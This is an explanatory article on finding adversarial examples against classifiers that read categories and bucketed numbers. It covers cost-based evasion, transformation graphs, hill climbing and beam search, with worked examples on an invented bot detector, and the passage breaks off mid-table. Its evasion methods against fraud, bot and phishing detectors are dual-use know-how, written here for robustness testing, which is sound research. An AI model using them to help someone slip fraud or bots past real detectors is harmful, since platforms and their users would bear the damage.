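# Hill-climbing search for adversarial examples against classifiers with categorical and bucketed inputs

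## Classifiers that read categories and buckets, and how they are evaded

Hill climbing is a simple method for finding inputs that fool a classifier, a program that sorts records into classes such as "fraud" and "not fraud". The attacker starts with a record that the classifier flags, tries every permitted change to a single field, keeps the change that most lowers the score that got the record flagged, and repeats until the record is no longer flagged. The method suits classifiers whose inputs are categories and number ranges, including many that detect payment fraud, bot accounts and malware, and many that score loan applications. Banks and platforms can run the same search on their own models to learn how few changes an attacker would need. Most research on fooling classifiers has dealt with images, where an attacker can brighten a pixel slightly. A card type can't be changed slightly,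 so methods developed for images do not carry over directly.

### From a record to a score

A *categorical feature* takes one of a fixed set of values with no natural order, such as the type of a card or the app that posted a message. A *bucketed feature* starts as a number, but the designer replaces it with the interval it falls into, and the classifier receives only the interval. Buckets keep the order of the original numbers.

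Designers often cut the buckets at quantiles of the training data, so that each bucket holds roughly the same number of records but the widths are very uneven. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues built a bot detector this way from April 2016 data on Twitter accounts in *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018). With twenty buckets per number, one of their buckets for the count of tweets contains only the value 7, the next contains 8 and 9, and a much higher one runs from 56 to 766. Bucketing lets a simple model give each interval its own weight, so a number's effect need not rise or fall steadily. It also prevents an extreme value, such as 200,000 favourites on one account, from outweighing the rest of the sum.

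The classifier still needs numbers, so *one-hot encoding* writes each category or bucket as a row of zeros with a single one. Numbering the categories 1, 2 and 3 instead would give them an order and distances that they do not have. If the possible apps are automation software, a browser and a mobile phone, "browser" becomes (0, 1, 0). Similarly, the second of four buckets becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). Some accounts post from several apps, so Kulynych and colleagues split the list of apps into six yes/no fields with two positions each. Their detector also has eleven bucketed features, so its input is a row of up to 232 positions, of which exactly 17 hold a one.

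From this row the classifier computes a *score* and compares it with a threshold. Here a higher score means "flag", and the attacker wants it lower. For a linear classifier the score is

s(x) = w · x + b,

where x is the encoded row, w a list of weights and b a constant, and the classifier flags the record if s(x) is above 0. Since each feature contributes a single one to the row, the product w · x amounts to looking up one weight per feature and adding them. A linear classifier on one-hot inputs is therefore a points table. Logistic regression, the main model in the Twitter experiment, also turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so that a score of 0 corresponds to 50%. It classified 88% of the test accounts correctly, against a baseline of 65%. Neural networks and collections of decision trees arrive at their scores by longer routes, but the comparison with a threshold at the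 end is the same.

### Flat stretches and jumps

When a classifier reads a number as a bucket, changing the number affects the score only if the number moves into another bucket. In the Twitter detector, an account with 56 tweets can post 710 more without changing the part of the input that encodes the tweet count. If an account with 7 tweets posts one more, it crosses into the next bucket, and the score shifts by the difference between two weights. The size of that shift depends on the weights the classifier learned, and the attacker cannot infer it from how far the raw number moved.

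Changing an input has no effect on the score if the value stays in the same bucket, but even a small change may have a large effect if it crosses an edge. The score is therefore a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere, which makes it difficult to attack by following the slope. Decision trees also produce step functions, even on unbucketed data, because they only test whether a number is above or below a cutoff.

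### A small bot detector

From here on, the example is an invented detector with three features, which is small enough to check by hand. The features are the app an account posts from, the account's age and its number of replies. Age and number of replies are each split into four buckets, with bucket 1 the lowest.

| Feature | Points for each value |
|---|---|
| App | automation 2.0; browser 0.5; mobile −0.5 |
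| Account age | bucket 1: 1.0; bucket 2: 0.6; bucket 3: 0.1; bucket 4: −0.4 |
| Replies | bucket 1: 0.8; bucket 2: −0.1; bucket 3: −0.3; bucket 4: −0.4 |

The detector adds the three entries and a constant of −1.2, and flags the account if the total is above 0. The starting account posts through automation software, is new and has hardly replied to anyone. Its score is 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 2.6. In logistic regression, that score corresponds to a 93% probability of a bot.

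The app matters most in this table, with 2.5 points between its best and worst values, compared with 1.4 for age and 1.2 for replies. The points for age fall fairly evenly from bucket to bucket, but most of the drop for replies comes between buckets 1 and 2, which takes 0.9 off the score. The next two steps take off only 0.2 and 0.1. The detector flags 20 of the 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 possible records.

### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

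An *adversarial example* is an input changed so that the classifier makes the decision the attacker wants. If the starting account switches to a browser and moves up one bucket in both age and replies, its score becomes 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the detector lets it through. Kulynych and colleagues list real accounts for which such small changes would have worked. One posted from a browser, a phone and some other app. Dropping the other app and increasing the number of favourites by one bucket raised the classifier's confidence that the owner was human from 12% to 54%.

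A flagged record usually has many adversarial examples, but most are of little interest, because an attacker who changes everything will probably get through. Researchers therefore tend to look for the one that takes the least effort to reach. In the usual formulation, given by Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, the attacker seeks the input x′ that minimises c(x′, x) among all inputs the classifier accepts, where c(x′, x) measures how hard it is to change the original x into x′. When all features are yes/no fields, c is typically the number of fields that differ.

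In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) argue against looking only for the smallest change that evades a classifier. They say a real attacker with a given budget has no reason to stop just past the threshold and would rather use the whole budget to look as innocent as possible. In their view, the smallest change measures how sensitive a classifier is, but a security test should plot how many attacks succeed as the budget grows. This objection is stronger when the attacker is unsure of the exact threshold, and weaker when each change costs money and only the decision matters.

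How an attacker searches depends on what the attacker can observe. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), separates attacks with full knowledge of the model from attacks that only send it queries, and divides the second group by what comes back. That gives three levels:

- With *white-box* access the attacker knows the model's parameters. For the small bot detector, this means having the points table.
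- With *score access* the attacker can submit records and read off the scores. Moving the starting account to reply bucket 2 returns 1.7 in place of 2.6, so the attacker learns that the change helped, and by how much.
- With *decision access* the attacker learns only "flagged" or "not flagged". The same change returns "flagged" both before and after, and the attacker learns almost nothing from it.

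White-box access is a strong assumption, and NIST studies it because it tests a system against the worst case. But no attacker starts from complete ignorance. Biggio and Roli point out that someone who wants to evade a malware detector must at least know what sort of features it uses, since inserting code that never runs achieves nothing if the detector judges programs by their behaviour when they run. Buckets add another difficulty, because an attacker who does not know where the edges lie may waste a change that stays inside a bucket. An attacker with score access can tell that this has happened because the score stays the same, but one with decision access cannot distinguish a change that did nothing from one that helped but not enough.

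### From spam to images

Biggio and Roli trace the subject to work on spam filters around 2004, ten years before the work on image classifiers with which accounts often begin. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues asked which changes would get a spam message past a filter at the least total cost, assuming that the spammer knew the filter completely. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each word separately and adds up the scores, like a points table. Finding the exact answer is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. In the simplest version, the spammer may only add words, and every added word has the same cost. The best strategy is then to add words greedily, starting with the most innocent-looking. When the spammer could add up to 20 words per message, all 481 spam messages in a test collection got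 past a filter that had missed 94 of them in their original form.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought it unrealistic to assume that a spammer would know the filter. Their attacker sees only the filter's decisions, by sending trial messages to a test account. They called the lowest cost of getting past the filter the "minimal adversarial cost", and they proved that the type of input makes a large difference. Against a linear classifier with continuous inputs, the attacker needs to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, by as much as necessary. Yes/no features can each be flipped only once, so the attacker has to combine several. Even deciding whether a given yes/no feature can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, so no fast general solution is known.

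Lowd and Meek look for a spam message that evades the filter with few changes. They start from a legitimate message and undo its differences from the spam one at a time, or replace two differences with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. If every change counts equally, the result never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes. They tested this on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Between 16% and 28% of runs could not start because swapping words between the two messages did not reveal any single word that changed the filter's decision. More than half of the remaining runs ended within 17% of the minimum, and none exceeded it by more than 50%.

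According to Biggio and Roli, defenders had begun before 2010 to train linear filters to spread their weight more evenly over the words, so that a spammer would have to change more of them. Some also hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files had worked for only 0.025% of the files. The detector seemed robust only because the attack was suited to linear classifiers, and a better attack later evaded it. Surviving a weak search, whether by hill climbing or any other method, is therefore very little evidence that a classifier is robust.

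The better attack followed the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. Two groups found it independently in 2013. Biggio's group was trying to evade malware detectors. Szegedy's group wanted to understand what image networks had learned, and searched for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer. They expected to have to change the depicted object visibly, but almost invisible changes were enough. That result drew far more attention than the work on spam had, and research moved to images, where, as NIST notes, the inputs are continuous and gradient methods apply directly.

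### How many records there are to search

Without a gradient to follow, an attacker can try every record, but this is practical only for small classifiers. The small bot detector requires just 48 sums. The Twitter detector of Kulynych and colleagues is modest by commercial standards, but it has eleven bucketed features, such as the numbers of tweets, retweets and replies and the age of the account, and six yes/no fields for apps. With twenty buckets per feature, this allows up to 20¹¹ × 2⁶ records, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁶. A computer that scored a million of them per second would take about 400 years. Some of these records are contradictory, such as a record with all six app fields ticked and a total of one app, but excluding them still leaves far too many to try.

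The attacker can instead look only at nearby records. A *move* is one permitted change to one feature, and a record's *neighbours* are the records one move away. In the Twitter experiment, a move shifts a bucketed feature one bucket up or down, or switches one app on or off. A record therefore has at most 11 × 2 + 6 = 28 neighbours, and fewer if any bucketed feature is already in its highest or lowest bucket. The starting account in the small example has four neighbours: two with a different app, one with age a step higher, and one with replies a step higher.

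When Kulynych and colleagues increased the number of buckets from 5 to 100, the number of possible records grew from about 3 × 10⁹ to 6 × 10²³, but the number of neighbours never exceeded 28. Finer buckets do lengthen the route, because an account must cross more edges to get from a low reply count to a high one.

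## What counts as the smallest change

The starting account in the small bot detector gets through if it switches to mobile and moves up one age bucket, or if it switches to a browser and moves up three. Either change brings the score to −0.3. Which change is smaller depends on the moves the attacker can make and on how one measures them.

### Moves, paths and the minimum cost

Kulynych and colleagues describe the attacker's options with a *transformation graph*, G = (V, E, ω). V is the set of records that the attacker can produce. E contains an edge from record x to record x′ if a single move turns x into x′, and ω(x, x′) is the positive cost of that move. The edges are directed because some moves can't be reversed. For example, an account can't get younger. The graph's builder can also enforce rules between features by leaving out records that break them. The graph doesn't depend on the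 classifier, so the same graph can be used to compare several classifiers.

An attacker who makes several moves follows a path through the graph, and the *path cost* is the sum of the costs along it:

W(x₁ → x₂ → … → xₙ) = ω(x₁, x₂) + ω(x₂, x₃) + … + ω(xₙ₋₁, xₙ).

Several paths may lead to the same record. C(x, x′) stands for the cost of the cheapest path from x to x′, and the *minimum cost* for record x is

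c*(x) = min C(x, x′),

where x′ ranges over all records that the attacker can reach from x and that have s(x′) ≤ 0. If the attacker cannot reach any such record, x has no minimum cost, and no amount of spending will get it through. Averaging c* over malicious records gives a single figure for a classifier, which Zhang and colleagues use under the name "hardness of evasion".

For the small bot detector, suppose that switching to mobile costs $10, switching to a browser costs $5, and each step up costs $3 for age and $6 for replies. Reaching mobile through a browser would cost $15, so C uses the direct price of $10. The account has to lose 2.6 points, and changing one feature is not enough, since even the switch to mobile removes only 2.5. The table lists the six changes that flip the decision but stop working if the attacker undoes any part of them.

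| Change to the starting account | Features changed | Moves | Distance between encoded rows | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile; age up 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | $13 |
| Browser; age up 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | $14 |
| Browser; age up 1; replies up 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | $14 |
| Mobile; replies up 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | $16 |
| Browser; replies up 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | $17 |
| Age up 3; replies up 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | $27 |

Any other change that flips the decision includes one of these six and costs more. The minimum cost is therefore $13, for the switch to mobile and one step in age. Kulynych and colleagues also search for a safer result for the attacker, in which the classifier rates the account as human with at least 75% confidence. In logistic regression this means a score of about −1.1 or lower, which costs at least $19 to reach in the small detector.

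### Four measures of size

Researchers measure the size of a change in four ways, one for each column of numbers in the table. The simplest is the number of features changed. Another is the number of moves, where shifting a feature by one bucket or switching the app counts as one move. Kulynych and colleagues use this measure in their main Twitter experiment, where accounts needed an average of 2.2 moves to flip the decision and 3.9 to reach 75% confidence. The distance column gives the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two encoded rows at each position. The money column gives the sum of the prices.

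These measures rank changes differently. Raising age and replies by three buckets each changes fewer features than combining a browser change with one age step and one reply step, and it has a smaller distance. But it takes twice as many moves and costs almost twice as much. Switching to mobile with one reply step changes fewer features than that combination, takes fewer moves and has a smaller distance, but it costs $2 more.

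Most methods developed for images rely on distance. Changing a one-hot feature turns a one into a zero and a zero into a one, which adds 2 to the L1 distance whatever the two values are. The L1 distance is therefore twice the number of features changed and does not reflect the order of the buckets, so moving age from bucket 1 to bucket 4 counts the same as moving it to bucket 2. Kulynych and colleagues get around this by adding up distances along the path, at 2 per move, instead of comparing only the first and last rows. The L∞ distance, which is the largest difference in any one position, is even less informative because it equals 1 whether the attacker changes one feature or all of them.

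A single distance limit is also hard to set when inputs mix categories with unbucketed numbers. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) points out that switching a category always produces a large, fixed distance, while a number can change by a tiny amount. A limit tight enough to restrain the numbers may therefore forbid every category change, and one loose enough to allow category changes may let the numbers go almost anywhere. Benchmarks still have this problem. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for fraud and credit models, allows its main attack an L∞ distance of 0.1 on rescaled numbers and one-hot categories. Switching a card type changes two positions by 1 each, so an attack within this limit can never make the switch.

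In *CaFA* (2025), Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues treat ordered and categorical features separately. They let each ordered feature move by at most a set fraction of its range, one thirtieth in their main experiments, and then try to change as few features as possible. This is a reasonable compromise when nothing is known about how much effort it takes to change each feature. But it assumes that moving a thirtieth of the range takes about as much effort in one feature as in another, which is doubtful for, say, an account's age and its number of replies.

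Distance can also make a classifier look weaker than it is. If the positions of an encoded row could take any value, the nearest way past the small bot detector would be to lower "automation" from 1 to −0.3, an L1 distance of 1.3. No real account can have that value, and the nearest real accounts that get through are at a distance of 4. In the Twitter experiment, the minimum cost using only changes a real account could make was up to 26 times the continuous distance, and up to 486 times when the attacker wanted 75% confidence.

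### One bucket at a time, or any bucket

In the Twitter experiment, a bucketed feature moves one bucket at a time. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) instead lets a feature jump to any of its values in a single move. If every move counts as one, this difference affects which change is smallest. Suppose the owner of the starting account cannot switch apps. The only way to change the classifier's output is then to raise age and replies to their highest buckets, which takes six single-bucket moves but only two jumps. With jumps, five of the six changes in the table tie for the smallest.

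The right definition depends on the feature. Someone who buys replies pays for each one, so a jump should cost as much as the steps it replaces. The minimum cost in money is then the same under both definitions, and only the search differs. With jumps, the starting account has eight neighbours instead of four, and an account in the Twitter detector has up to 215 instead of 28. Age is different because an attacker can replace a new account with an old one. If a dealer sold accounts in the highest age bucket for $4 extra, compared with $9 for three separate steps, the minimum cost in the small detector would fall from $13 to $9.

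Allowing an attacker more kinds of change can lower the minimum effort needed to evade a classifier but never raise it, since every earlier option remains available. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*. They allow the owner of a phishing site only to remove suspicious traits, and reason that if such a limited attacker can evade detection with little effort, one with more options can too. They score each change by the time it takes. A change that the attacker can make within a day scores 1 or 2 units, and full changes that take weeks, such as building up traffic, score 8.

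Allagan and colleagues compared four classifiers, from logistic regression to XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method. The median minimum cost was 2 for all four, although their accuracy ranged from 93% to 97%. They conclude that the cost of the available moves matters more than the type of classifier. They also prove a "cost floor", which states that if a fraction α of the flagged sites can escape with a single lowest-cost move, then at least that fraction has a minimum cost no higher than the cost of that move. This follows directly from the definition of minimum cost, and α depends on the classifier, so the support for their conclusion comes from the equal medians. These are a coarse comparison because so many moves cost 1 or 2.

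### Should cost replace distance?

Kireev and colleagues argue that researchers should measure a change to categorical or bucketed inputs by what it costs the attacker, not by distance. Work on images usually requires a change to be imperceptible and uses a small distance as a proxy for that. Their example is a fraud detector that reads the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. If a fraudster starts with $200 from an Android phone, it is unclear whether anyone would "perceive" a change to $201, and the question makes even less sense for a change to an iPhone.

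This is a good objection to distances, but imperceptibility can be defined without them. He et al. count a changed record as imperceptible if it fits the statistical pattern of the original data, so that an outlier test would not flag it. The switch to an iPhone then passes if $200 payments from iPhones are common. However, this definition does not measure how much the record changed. A $2,000 payment from an iPhone may be just as ordinary, and the definition gives no way to tell which of the two records is closer to the original.

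Kireev and colleagues add that imperceptibility may not matter to a fraudster. Someone who can get $2,000 past the detector has no reason to settle for $201 just because it looks more like the original payment. This holds when the classifier is the only check. If a person or an outlier test also examines payments, the fraudster has to avoid standing out, and Ben-Tov and colleagues include this among their aims. Even then, a reviewer who sees only the changed payment cannot tell how far it is from the original. Closeness matters mainly when the bank can compare the payment with the customer's history and notice, for example, that the phone and card changed overnight. Kireev and colleagues suggest treating detection as an expense, which the attacker estimates from the chance of being caught and subtracts from the proceeds.

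Kireev and colleagues conclude from these two points that cost should replace distance. Costs work for any type of feature, can differ between raising and lowering a value, and add up when the attacker changes several features. Cost and distance can diverge widely for credit scores, which an applicant can improve by paying someone with excellent credit to share an account. They assume that each deal costs $10,000 and moves the score halfway from its current value to the maximum of 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first distance is five times the second. They invented this formula for illustration, since credit agencies do not publish how they calculate scores.

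The weaknesses of distance alone do not show that money is the right replacement. Phishing sites often last only a day or two, so their owners may run out of time before they run out of money. Ben-Tov and colleagues object that someone has to set prices by hand for each application, and that prices for one do not carry over to another. This is a problem for a benchmark with many datasets, but much less of one for a bank that tests its own model. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on tables of data, still gives imperceptibility as the aim of such attacks and lists attacks with a financial budget as one approach among several.

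### When the defender does not know the prices

A bank may know its own model perfectly but have little idea what a stolen card costs. Kireev and colleagues argue that a lower bound on each price is enough. If no estimated price exceeds the real one, every path costs at least as much in reality as in the estimate, including the cheapest path that flips the decision. If the bank finds a minimum cost of $50 using such estimates, the attacker must pay at least $50.

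The reasoning holds only if the list of moves is complete and no price is set too high. In the small detector, $3 may be a safe lower bound for one age step, but the $13 estimate is too high if the attacker can buy an old account for $4. A bound can also be too low to be useful. Zero is a lower bound on any price, but using it would make every classifier seem worthless unless the attacker cannot flip its output at all.

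Lower bounds are less help to a defender who wants to train a better classifier. In their 2023 experiments on card fraud, Kireev and colleagues trained models to resist attackers with budgets of up to $30. At the highest budgets, the models lost so much accuracy that ignoring every feature the attacker could change would have been better. But attackers made large profits when their budget was far above the one assumed in training. Kireev and colleagues therefore conclude that the main limitation of their work is the need to estimate the attacker's costs, budget and rewards.

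Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, show how much harm a wrong cost estimate can do. They study linear classifiers in settings such as lending, where honest applicants also change their data to get a better decision. For any two different cost functions of the kind they consider, they construct data on which a classifier that is perfect under one does no better than chance under the other. Real data need not be so unfavourable, but even a cautious estimate can do harm in such settings, because a lender who thinks that improving an application is easier than it is will set the bar too high and turn away good applicants who cannot reach it. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore choose the classifier with the best worst-case result over a set of plausible cost functions, an approach that *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) had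 also proposed.

### What it costs to disguise a Twitter bot

In 2018, Kulynych and colleagues used real prices in their transformation graph. They found online services that charged about $2 to write a tweet or reply and about $0.025 for a like or retweet. They let the attacker change only four features of an account: its number of tweets, number of replies, average likes per tweet, and average retweets per tweet. The attacker could only increase these, because the services sold activity but did not remove it. The researchers used an exact search to find the minimum cost for each account.

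| Confidence required that the account is human | Accounts with an adversarial example | Lowest minimum cost | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | $0.02 | $35.7 | $281.6 |
| 75% | 19% | $3.8 | $57.6 | $218.2 |

The test set contained 41 accounts that the classifier flagged as bots, so these percentages correspond to about 29 and 8 accounts. The averages cover only the accounts that could meet the requirement, which is why the highest cost falls when the requirement becomes stricter. For the same reason, the difference between $35.7 and $57.6 does not measure what extra confidence costs for a typical account. The other accounts failed because of the limited set of changes an attacker could buy. That set excluded a change of app, which had been part of many of the cheapest disguises when every feature could be changed. If the classifier was initially more than about 80%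 confident that an account was a bot, buying activity was unlikely to help.

The dollar figures are lower bounds. The classifier receives only the bucket, so the cheapest way to reach a higher one is to stop at its lower edge. Kulynych and colleagues multiply the distance to that edge by the price per unit. An account with 40 tweets needs 16 more to reach the bucket that starts at 56, which costs $32. An attacker who doesn't know where the edge is may buy 30 and pay $60 for the same effect. The bound is probably looser for likes and retweets because those features are averages per tweet, so raising the average by one takes an extra like or retweet for every tweet. The bounds assume that the attacker uses these services at these prices, and a cheaper supplier would lower them.

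### Gain and utility

Whether an attacker will pay $35.7 depends on what the disguised account is worth. Kireev and colleagues call the attacker's reward from a successful attack the *gain*, g(x′), and define *utility* as what remains after costs:

u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′).

The attacker goes ahead if the utility is at least a margin τ, which is zero for an attacker content to break even. If the gain doesn't depend on what the attacker changes, this condition sets a separate budget for each record, c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ, and the cheapest change that flips the classification is also the most profitable. An owner who expects to earn $20 from the starting account would pay $13 to disguise it, but not $27.

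In Kireev and colleagues' card-fraud data, the attacker gains the amount of the payment. They estimate that changing the device type costs $0.10, a new email domain $0.20 and another type of card about $20. Changing the card would therefore lose money on a $15 payment but leave about $180 on a $200 one. A test that gives the attacker the same budget for every payment may count attacks that would lose money on small payments and leave out expensive attacks that would be profitable on large ones.

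Earlier work on strategic classification, which studies people who change their data to get a better decision, usually assumes that everyone gains equally from that decision. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) the gain is 1, so people change their data only if the change costs less than 1 and gets them accepted. The costs differ between groups, and the paper shows that this causes errors no classifier can eliminate without treating the groups differently.

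Differences in gain also affect how well a defence works. On loan applications, where the gain is the amount of credit, Kireev and colleagues found that training against a fixed budget gave little protection from attackers who sought profit, and with some settings even increased their profit. Training that assumed a larger budget for larger loans protected better against these attackers and also made the models more robust to attackers with a fixed budget.

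## How hill climbing finds a change that flips the decision

Most classifiers accept far too many possible records for an attacker to compare them all. Hill climbing compares only the current record's neighbours, moves to the best one, and repeats from there.

### The procedure

The attacker needs a record to disguise, a list of permitted moves with their costs, access to the score, and a budget. The search then goes as follows:

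1. Score the current record. If the score is 0 or lower, stop, because the record gets through.
2. List the neighbours of the current record, leaving out any that the search has already visited or that would exceed the budget.
3. If no neighbours remain, stop, because the search has reached a dead end.
4. Score the remaining neighbours and rank them.
5. Go to the best one, add the cost of the move to the total, and return to step 1.

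In pseudocode, with s for the score and ω for the cost of a move:

```
hill_climb(x, budget):
    current = x
    spent   = 0
    visited = {x}
    loop:
        if s(current) <= 0:
            return current, spent
        options = [n in neighbours(current)
                   if n not in visited
                   and spent + ω(current, n) <= budget]
        if options is empty:
            return "failed"
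        best    = the option that ranks first
        spent   = spent + ω(current, best)
        visited = visited + {best}
        current = best
```

All of this happens on a computer. The attacker changes the real account only once the search has found a record that gets through.

Very little of the procedure depends on the application. trickster's *Guide*, the manual for the software library behind the Twitter experiment, describes three functions that the user must supply. The first lists a record's neighbours and the cost of reaching each, the second tests whether the decision has flipped, and the third gives every record an identifier so that the search can tell which records it has already visited. In the manual's example, a classifier calls an account a bot if it has fewer likes than tweets, and the account starts with 15 tweets and 5 likes. Adding a like costs 10 and every other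 move costs 1, so the lowest-cost way to flip the decision is to delete ten tweets. If the attacker cannot delete tweets, the user leaves that move out of the first function, and the lowest-cost way is then to add ten likes, for a total of 100.

### How many queries it takes

If each record has at most N neighbours and the search takes T steps, it needs at most 1 + T × N queries. An account in the Twitter detector has up to 28 neighbours, and flipping the decision took an average of 2.2 moves. A search that makes about that many moves needs around 60 queries, or around 110 to reach 75% confidence. If a feature can jump to any bucket in one move, each step needs up to 215 queries, but the search may take fewer steps.

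Long inputs need more queries because they increase both T and N. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared search methods that fool text classifiers by replacing words with synonyms. A text of W words with up to K synonyms each has up to W × K neighbours, and a search that changes each word at most once can take W steps, so the number of queries grows with W² × K. With the same source of synonyms, hill climbing against a classifier built on the language model BERT needed an average of 35 queries for short film reviews and 810 for longer Yelp reviews.

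These numbers are small for someone testing a model on their own computer. They become a problem when a defender trains the model on adversarial examples, because new ones are needed throughout training. Kireev and colleagues report that their search needs thousands of queries and can take seconds per example. They considered this too slow for training, so they trained with an approximate gradient method instead.

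### One search with different queues

Hill climbing is a type of *best-first search*, a family of algorithms that keep a queue of records to examine. At each step, the search takes the best-ranked record from the queue and checks whether it flips the decision. If it does not, the search adds that record's neighbours to the queue and continues. Kulynych and colleagues show that all the algorithms in this table differ only in the length of the queue and the ranking rule.

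| Records kept in the queue | Ranked by | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any rule | hill climbing |
| B | any rule | beam search |
| no limit | estimated distance still to go | greedy best-first search |
| no limit | cost so far | uniform-cost search |
| no limit | cost so far plus estimated cost still to go | A* search |

With an unlimited queue, the search can return to an earlier alternative when a promising route fails. If the number of reachable records is finite, it will eventually find one that flips the decision, provided one exists. That record may not be the cheapest unless the ranking takes cost into account, as in uniform-cost search. In the small detector, uniform-cost search examines the 13 records that cost less than $13, including the starting account, and then reaches the $13 answer. Keeping every alternative can take enormous amounts of memory and time on a large graph.

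Beam search is a compromise between hill climbing and a full search, and programmers implement it in two ways. Kireev and colleagues take one record at a time from a queue of at most B records, which can be different numbers of moves from the start. In each round, TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for attacking text classifiers, expands all B candidates and keeps the B best new texts. With B = 1, both versions reduce to hill climbing.

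A wider beam can find a worse answer than a narrower one, because an extra candidate can lead to neighbours that look good and push a better route out of the queue. *Beam Search* (Lemons, Linares López and colleagues, 2022) presents a variant in which widening the beam never makes the answer worse. With ordinary beam search, someone who has time for a beam of 100 should also keep the answers from narrower beams.

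### When no neighbour is better

In most textbooks, hill climbing stops as soon as no neighbour improves on the current record. The pseudocode above has no such test. It goes to the best unvisited neighbour even if the score gets worse. A best-first search with a queue of one does the same, because it has already taken the current record out of the queue and has nowhere else to go. The textbook version needs one more line before the move:

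```
        if s(best) >= s(current): return "failed"
```

The two versions behave identically on the small detector, where some move lowers the score until every feature has its lowest-scoring value. They would differ if reply bucket 2 added 0.9 points instead of −0.1 and the attacker could change only the number of replies, one bucket at a time. The textbook version would stop immediately at bucket 1, which adds only 0.8. The other version would cross bucket 2 and reach bucket 3, where the score would be 1.1 points lower than at the start.

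A search that accepts worse records can go back and forth between the same two, so the pseudocode keeps a list of visited records to prevent this. TextAttack's beam search has no such list, but Yoo and colleagues, who ran their experiments with the toolkit, allowed each word to change only once, which rules out loops. The beam search also returns the best text from its last round, so a failed search may return a worse text than one it found earlier. This doesn't matter to an attacker who cares only about flipping the decision, but it could mislead someone using failed searches to measure how far the score can fall.

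### How to rank the neighbours

The simplest rule is to choose the neighbour with the lowest score, which requires only score access. Kulynych and colleagues used this rule in an experiment on protecting people from surveillance, because the classifier's features made it hard to estimate how many more changes were needed. The classifier tried to recognise visits to censored websites from encrypted traffic on the anonymity network Tor. The search added dummy packets one at a time until the classifier no longer recognised the visit. Each search was limited to 5,000 iterations, and it succeeded within that limit for all 577 traffic recordings.

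Another rule ranks neighbours by their estimated distance to the threshold. For a linear classifier and L1 distance, the estimate is

r(x) = |s(x)| / max |wᵢ|,

where max |wᵢ| is the largest weight, ignoring signs. The largest weight in the small detector is 2.0, so the starting account is at a distance of 2.6/2.0 = 1.3. This is the same distance as that of the impossible account with −0.3 in the "automation" position. For a linear classifier, every record has the same divisor, so among flagged neighbours the rule gives the same order as the score.

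The order can change if the classifier is non-linear, because the divisor is then the size of the gradient, which varies from record to record. It can also change if the search adds the cost so far, as A* does, and the moves have different costs. In the main Twitter experiment, every move had the same cost, so A* with a queue of one also chose the neighbour with the lowest score, at least until a neighbour flipped the decision.

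Distance estimates of this kind work for categories when all moves cost the same, because every change of category has a distance of 2 under one-hot encoding. They do not work directly with dollar prices. *URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a general toolkit for such attacks, is therefore only partly right that these estimates are poorly suited to categories. Kulynych and colleagues suggest adapting them by multiplying each position by a price, but they left the details to later work and used uniform-cost search in their experiment with real prices.

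Kireev and colleagues include price directly in their *Universal Greedy* rule. For a move from x to x′, they calculate

(s(x) − s(x′)) / ω(x, x′),

and choose the move with the highest value. This is the drop in the score per unit of cost. They took the idea from problems such as filling a fixed budget with items, where a good strategy is often to take the items with the most value per dollar. If every move has the same cost, the rule is equivalent to choosing the lowest score.

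They compared Universal Greedy with three alternatives, all with a queue of one. One added the cost and a multiple of the score, as in A*. *Potential Search* divided the score by the money left in the budget, so that a record close to the threshold ranked higher if the attacker could still afford several moves. *Basic Greedy* used the classifier's confidence after the move instead of the change in confidence. Universal Greedy had the highest success rate, or came within 0.2 percentage points of it, in every setting they tested.

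### The small detector, move by move

The starting account has a score of 2.6, and its age and replies can only go up, one bucket at a time. Suppose first that every move takes the same effort, so the search selects the move that gives the lowest score.

| Neighbour | Score at step 1 | Score at step 2, after switching to mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile | **0.1** | – |
| Browser | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Age up 1 | 2.2 | −0.3 |
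| Replies up 1 | 1.7 | **−0.8** |

The search switches to mobile, which leaves the account just above the threshold, and then raises replies by one bucket, which flips the decision. No single move is enough, so this two-move change is as small as possible. The search needs seven queries if the attacker saves earlier scores instead of requesting them again.

With the dollar prices from the previous section, this route costs $10 + $6 = $16, while the cheapest costs $13. The lowest-score rule doesn't take price into account, so the second step uses a $6 move that lowers the score by 0.9 instead of a $3 move that lowers it by 0.4, even though either would flip the decision.

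The Universal Greedy rule takes price into account. The next table gives the drop in score per dollar, with the chosen move in bold. Switching to mobile costs $10 whichever app the account is using.

| Move | Step 1, from 2.6 | Step 2, from 1.1 | Step 3, from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, $5 | **0.30** | – | – |
| Mobile, $10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Age up 1, $3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | **0.13** |
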